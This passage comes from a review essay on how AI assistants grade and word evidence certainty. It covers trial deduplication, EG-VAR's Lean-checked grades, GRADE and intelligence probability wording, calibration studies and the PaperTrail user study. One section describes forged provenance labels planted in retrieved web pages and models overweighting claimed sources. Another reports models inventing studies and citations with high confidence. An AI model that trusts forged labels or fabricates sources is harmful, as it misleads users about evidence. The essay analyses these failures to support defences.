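| | Three reports of one trial | Three independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Model with a weight of 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Such a model would be too sure in one case and not sure enough in the other. Kawada and Kellis confirmed experimentally that a second message adds less than the first, and that the order of the messages matters. *Whose Facts Win?* found that simply repeating a table swayed every model, which suggests that real copies can be very persuasive.

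The remedy is to count trials instead of documents. Many trials have a registration number, so a program could group reports by that number before the model reads them and present each group as one piece of evidence. For a pooled analysis, the program would need the numbers of all the included trials. Older studies without a number are harder to group, and someone may have to match them by authors, dates and number of patients.

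### Forged labels

Anyone can write "Source: Cochrane 2024. Certainty of evidence: high" on a web page. If an assistant retrieves the page, those words enter the model's input, where they look just like a genuine label.

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of message provenance. Claimed provenance is what the text says about its own origin. Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the place reserved for results from a tool. Authenticated provenance is an origin that something outside the text has established. In their experiments, models gave extra weight to a value when it came in the tool's position, and also when a user's message merely said that a calculator had reported it.

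They argue that text can't prove its own origin. Suppose a model decides how much to trust a message using only the message's text. If a genuine source and a forger could both have written the same text, the model must treat the two cases identically, so anyone who can write that text receives whatever extra trust the model gives the genuine source. A more capable model has the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

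A standard result in statistics shows how much a detector could achieve. If half of the messages are forged, the lowest possible error rate is:

$$P_{\text{err}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much genuine and forged messages differ. It is 1 if no text could come from both and 0 if the two are indistinguishable. A model might learn to spot the clues a clumsy forger leaves, but if a forger copies the format perfectly, TV falls to 0 and even the best detector is wrong half the time.

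To prevent forgery, Kawada and Kellis suggest attaching a message authentication code, a short tag that a program computes from the message and a secret key. A program that holds the key recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag. Trusty URIs, the identifiers that contain a hash of a nanopublication, show that a record hasn't changed. But anyone can compute a hash for a forged record, so a program still needs a key to check who issued it.

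The program has to check labels outside the text. If it just added the word "authenticated" to the prompt, forgers would start adding it too. It would be safer for the program to remove every label it can't authenticate before the model reads the page. Authentication only establishes who issued a label, though, so a grade correctly signed by Cochrane could still be wrong.

An assistant can also invent provenance. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, give the example of asking what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. A fluent answer looks the same whether or not the study exists. They prove that training can't teach a model to tell the truth in such cases if checking the answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, because the supervisor then rewards a real study and an invented one equally.

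Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help. In Mason and Anand's tests of four families of open models, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, worse than chance, because the models were most confident when they made things up. The spread of a model's probabilities for the next word was more informative, with an AUC of 0.76. But it failed on citations, because the models produced invented ones with more certainty than real ones.

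The proof applies only when checking takes too much work, and structured provenance can make some checks easier. Searching for every study that Dr Yamamoto might have written takes time, but a program can quickly look up a PubMed number to find out whether the paper exists. Finding out whether the paper supports the answer still takes more work.

### Reserving the top grade for checked results

In the strictest design so far, the language model cannot assign the top grade. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables of data. It has four grades: verified, supported, plausible and speculative. The model can propose answers, but only Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can assign the "verified" grade.

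Take the question of which US state has the highest rate of HIV. The process is roughly as follows:

1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a blank for the answer.
2. The model asks a tool to look up or calculate values from the table. The software running the tool records the request and the result, and attaches a proof that the tool really produced it. The model can't create this proof itself.
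3. A rule called a lift connects the contents of the table to the world. For example, it might allow the step from "this row has the largest number and its state column contains Alabama" to "Alabama has the highest rate". The lifts are prepared and audited in advance for each table.
4. The model writes a proof that its answer follows, and Lean checks every step. If no proof passes, the system abstains.

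Anyone can later run Lean on the saved proof without using the language model again.

The system may lower a grade, for instance because the data are old or the sources conflict, but it has no rule for raising one. A conclusion therefore can't outrank its weakest premise:

$$\text{grade}(\text{conclusion}) \le \min_i\, \text{grade}(\text{premise}_i)$$

This prevents a common error in which an assistant labels a claim as only plausible, uses it three steps later, and labels the result verified.

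Ren compared EG-VAR with simpler methods on 120 questions about ordinary tables, and on questions about tables with values altered to contradict what the model had learned in training. An answer about an altered table counted as correct if it followed the table. Ren tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but only Sonnet answered the questions about ordinary tables.

| Method | Ordinary tables (of 120) | Large alterations (of 20): Sonnet, Haiku | Small alterations (of 20): Sonnet, Haiku |
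|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the table | 107 | 16, 15 | 10, 8 |
| Model uses any of the tools | 113 | 16, 20 | 18, 20 |
| Model uses tools chosen for the table | 114 | 16, 20 | 18, 20 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

EG-VAR made no errors, but on the altered tables Haiku did equally well with ordinary tools. The gain on those tables came from stopping Sonnet, the stronger model, from using its own knowledge instead of the table's data.

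The perfect scores also depended on an automated process that had selected unambiguous questions and translated them into formal statements beforehand. When the models had to do the translation, Sonnet got 84.2% of the 120 questions right and the larger Claude Opus got 87.5%. The formal statement did not match the question in 3.3% of cases for Sonnet and 1.7% for Opus. The rest were mostly ambiguous questions and cases where the system abstained or gave up. Sonnet's 84.2% is lower than the 95% it achieved with ordinary tools, but the comparison is rough because this test counts ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key separately. In exchange, EG-VAR can decline to answer, and people can inspect its failures.

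Lean guarantees that a verified answer follows from recorded tool results and approved lifts. It can't guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the question, that the lifts are right or that the table is true. For example, one altered table listed Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres and Monte Rosa at 4,634. Mont Blanc is actually about 4,800 metres high, but EG-VAR would have verified that Monte Rosa is higher, and the test would have counted that as a success.

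The weakest-premise rule doesn't track probability either. It can grade the conclusion of a long argument too high, because small doubts about each premise add up without lowering the grade. When separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion, the grade can be too low. Several independent weak studies can together justify more confidence than any one of them, which is why medical reviewers pool small trials, but the rule has no way to raise the grade.

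Ren has tested the system only on single tables and leaves disagreement between sources to future work. For zinc, the system could verify that Cochrane rated the evidence "low", because a tool can look that up. For the system to verify that zinc shortens colds, someone would have to approve a lift that treats Cochrane's estimate as a fact about the world, and the low grade is a good reason to refuse.

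## How should certainty be put into words, and do readers act on it?

Most readers see an evidence grade as a word or two in a sentence, such as the "may" in "zinc may shorten colds". Even a correct grade can mislead if the writer picks the wrong word for it or readers take the word to mean something else.

### GRADE's wording

Reviewers used to describe evidence in many ways, including "limited evidence" and "no evidence to support", which can confuse readers. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, published a template in which one part of the sentence gives the certainty and another gives the size of the effect:

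| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
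| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

Writers can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". They describe a moderate effect without a word for its size, as in "probably reduces".

The word for an effect's size depends on the best estimate, not the confidence interval, because the interval's width is already counted in the certainty rating. In the Cochrane review of zinc, for instance, treated people were 48% less likely to still be ill at the end of follow-up, but the interval ran from 79% less likely to 27% more likely. The template gives "zinc may reduce the risk of still being ill, but the evidence is very uncertain", and it would be a mistake to write that zinc has no effect on this outcome.

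Two other results from the review show why certainty and effect size need separate words. Zinc taken during a cold shortened it by 2.37 days, with low certainty. Colds that people caught while already taking zinc were 0.63 days shorter, with moderate certainty. If two days is a large effect and 0.63 days a small but important one, the sentences are:

- Zinc taken during a cold may greatly shorten it.
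- Zinc taken beforehand probably shortens a cold slightly.

The larger effect has the weaker evidence. A writer with only one scale, from "strong" to "weak", would have to leave out either the size or the certainty.

Santesso and colleagues tested draft wordings in workshops and a survey of 110 people, of whom 72% were specialists in review or guideline methods and 13% were readers of reviews. Of the 85 who answered a question about what a conclusion should convey, 84 agreed that it should include both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. Respondents agreed less about the words for low certainty. Some commented that "may" could mean "may or may not", and 57% rejected a sentence with "suggests". "Suggests" stayed in the template, even though the researchers had planned to revise anything that more than 40% found unacceptable. The survey asked whether the sentences were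 acceptable but did not ask what people understood by them.

### The intelligence standard

US intelligence analysts use words for probability instead. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has seven levels. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
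| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts can also state how confident they are in a judgement, based partly on the quantity and quality of their sources. To avoid confusion, they must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But the standard doesn't define the confidence levels, and a National Intelligence University research paper reports that analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently.

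Writing the zinc claim in this style requires a probability. The earlier calculation gave a 78% to 99% probability that zinc shortens colds at all, depending on the assumed bias in the trials. At 78%, an analyst would write, "It is likely that zinc shortens colds. We have low confidence in this judgement because the trials disagree." At 91%, the analyst would write "very likely" instead.

An assistant that mixes the two styles will mislead people. "Zinc likely shortens colds" is correct under ICD 203 if the probability is 78%, but in GRADE "likely" means moderate certainty, which is one level too high for this claim. The climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A program that draws on all three fields would need to convert the words, or at least name the scale.

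### What readers take the words to mean

The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an older survey, asked intelligence analysts and policy officers what odds they attached to words like "probably". The analysts' most common answers were 75% for "probably", 70% for "likely" and 50% for "may". They agreed less about "may" than about "probably".

That is a problem for GRADE, which uses "may" to describe the evidence, not to give a probability. Someone who takes "zinc may shorten colds" to mean a 50% chance is estimating a lower probability than any calculated earlier. Patients might interpret "may" differently from intelligence officers, though.

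Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether adding numbers to verbal probabilities helps. They showed statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked what range of probabilities the reports' writers meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two would share 10 points out of 19, a score of 53%.

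| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up definition | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, mostly because fewer than half of the readers who had them ever used them. Printing the range in brackets in the sentence worked much better, although 18% of those readers' best estimates still fell outside it. Because these readers could copy the range, the result shows that they noticed the numbers, but not that they would make better decisions with them.

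Readers also interpreted negative words less consistently than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". An assistant should probably write "there is a 30% chance that it works" rather than "it is unlikely to work".

### Measuring calibration when the answer contains no number

Researchers can measure the calibration of prose by asking readers for probabilities. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts. A reader sees a paragraph from the model, ignores what they already know, and gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The researchers then compute expected calibration error (ECE) from the readers' forecasts.

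They trained Llama 2 7B to do well on this measure in two steps. First, the original model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary expressed high confidence in it. Llama learned to write such summaries. In the second step, reinforcement learning rewarded Llama according to the forecasts of a simulated reader:

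$$R = \log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the model favours is right 60% of the time. If its text leads readers to put 95% on that answer, the average reward is −1.23. If the text leads them to put 60% on it, the average is −0.67, so the reward is higher when the text conveys the right amount of doubt.

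The trained model had a much lower reader ECE than versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This was true for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science questions. Llama 2 is very old now, but the definition is still useful because it measures the text's effect on a reader.

Hedged text can still lead readers to the wrong answer. The trained model's sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gave Ireland and Scotland as his possible birthplaces. He was born in South Africa, so a reader who relied on the text would have split their probability between two wrong answers. Training the model, like training CalibRAG's forecaster, also requires questions with known answers, which rules out the zinc claim.

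### Do hedges match what the model "believes"?

Another approach compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses this score:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of assertions in the answer, $\mathrm{dec}(A_n)$ is how decisive assertion $n$ sounds, and $\mathrm{conf}(A_n)$ is the model's internal confidence in it. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by sampling more answers and measuring the share that do not contradict the assertion. Take the answer "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", using invented scores. The first assertion has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1.0, so its gap is 0. The second has a decisiveness of 0.5, but nine of ten samples are consistent with it, so its confidence is 0.9 and its gap is 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, which gives a score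 of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

To score decisiveness, researchers need to know how people read hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, takes the probability range for each hedge from psychological studies. A model might use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, and readers could then learn how the model uses the word.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average internal confidence for each hedge, then tested how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12, but its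 average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so its choice of hedge conveyed little about its confidence.

Most models appeared to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

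Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithful hedging is worth pursuing because the alternative, declining to answer, withholds too many correct answers. In their simulation, a model was wrong 25% of the time and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With accurate hedges, it could give those answers and mark them as doubtful.

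Their argument is about factual questions with clear answers, and it works less well for zinc. If a model writes "zinc shortens colds" in every sample, an answer faithful to the model's own uncertainty would have no hedge, even though the trials provide only low-certainty evidence. The assistant needs to hedge because of that evidence, however consistent its samples are.

When a grade is available, a program rather than the model should choose the word that expresses certainty. GRADEpro, the software reviewers use to prepare their tables, already drafts a sentence from the certainty and the effect size. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) similarly rewrites the hedges in a model's finished answer to fit a separate measure of confidence. This gave better results than prompting, though the wording can only be as good as that measure.

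### PaperTrail

Wording certainty carefully helps only if readers act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) studied whether detailed provenance changes what researchers do with a model's text.

PaperTrail breaks both the source papers and the model's answer into separate claims, then matches them. When a user clicks a claim in the answer, the interface highlights the matching claim from a paper, along with its evidence. Teal cards show the relevant claims the answer included, red cards show those it left out, and a bar shows the proportion covered. The comparison interface worked like an ordinary assistant with citations, where clicking a sentence brought up the source passage.

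The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces, in random order, for two tasks of about 20 minutes. In the first, they edited a 300-word summary that Google's Gemini had written of four papers on Mars exploration. In the second, they edited Gemini's defence of one of those papers against likely criticism. In both tasks they could ask the model questions about the papers.

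The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft each person kept. Someone who changed a quarter of the words would score about 0.75, and someone who changed nothing would score 1.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
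| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made the researchers more wary of the model, but they kept just as much of its text. Over half mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system also took about 90 seconds to answer a typed question.

There are reasons to doubt both the lower trust and the unchanged reliance. The lower trust may partly reflect annoyance, because people who found an interface less usable also trusted the model less, with a correlation above 0.7 for both interfaces. With only 26 people and such varied scores, the study could easily have missed a ten-point change in reliance. The reliance measure also gives the same score to people who leave a text unchanged after checking it and people who don't check it at all. One participant changed nothing but asked the model several questions to check its accuracy,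 and would have scored 1. Nobody assessed whether the edits made the texts more accurate, which matters more than how many words changed.

### Have readers been tested with grades?

PaperTrail displayed claims and sources without evidence grades. EvidenceGrade already shows doctors letter grades, but it is hard to find trials in which clinicians or the public see a grade beside an AI answer and then make a decision. The neurologists who rated answers from the rare-disease graph found them easier to verify, but they were not using the answers to treat patients.

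The closest experiment is probably *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which people judged claims with the help of an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and some evidence documents. They reported using the evidence most often (67.8% overall), regardless of the AI's stated certainty or whether its verdict was correct. Participants who got a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead of an explanation used the evidence significantly more than any other information.

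Many participants complained that the documents didn't name their sources. Some found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. The "2.37 days" in the zinc claim sounds precise, so it may make a low-certainty result more convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who piloted a similar task also asked for sources. The researchers left the names out to avoid biasing participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable.

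Provenance can change behaviour in simpler tasks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. Sources may have made a difference there because accepting or rejecting an answer takes much less work than rewriting 300 words. Labels can also change opinions but little else, as the "AI-generated" label did in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025).

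A proper trial of grades would give clinicians the same AI answer with a correct grade, a wrong grade or no grade, and record what they prescribe. If the wrong grade changed their decisions as much as the correct one, they would be following grades without checking them. If neither grade changed their decisions, showing grades would serve no practical purpose.

### Is a display worth it if behaviour doesn't change?

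The case for a tool like PaperTrail is that it may become less burdensome and more useful. Faster models would cut the 90-second wait, and researchers working on their own papers, without a 20-minute limit, might act on their doubts. Even if the author never opened the record, an editor or reviewer could use it months later to find an unsupported claim.

The case against the display is that it made the tool harder to use and produced no measured improvement in the work. Lower trust isn't a benefit in itself, because readers who become equally wary of right and wrong claims are no better at telling them apart and may start to reject good answers. A detailed display could even make people careless. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that some participants may have left the text unchanged because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any problem.

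On present evidence, the matching is worth doing, but the full panel is not worth showing to everyone. Developers could keep it one click away for people checking an important claim. Fewer than half of Wintle's readers ever opened a definition that required a click or hover, so the grade itself should go in the sentence, as in "Zinc may shorten a cold by about two days (low-certainty evidence, Cochrane 2024)." This adds only a few words, so even a small effect on decisions would justify it.
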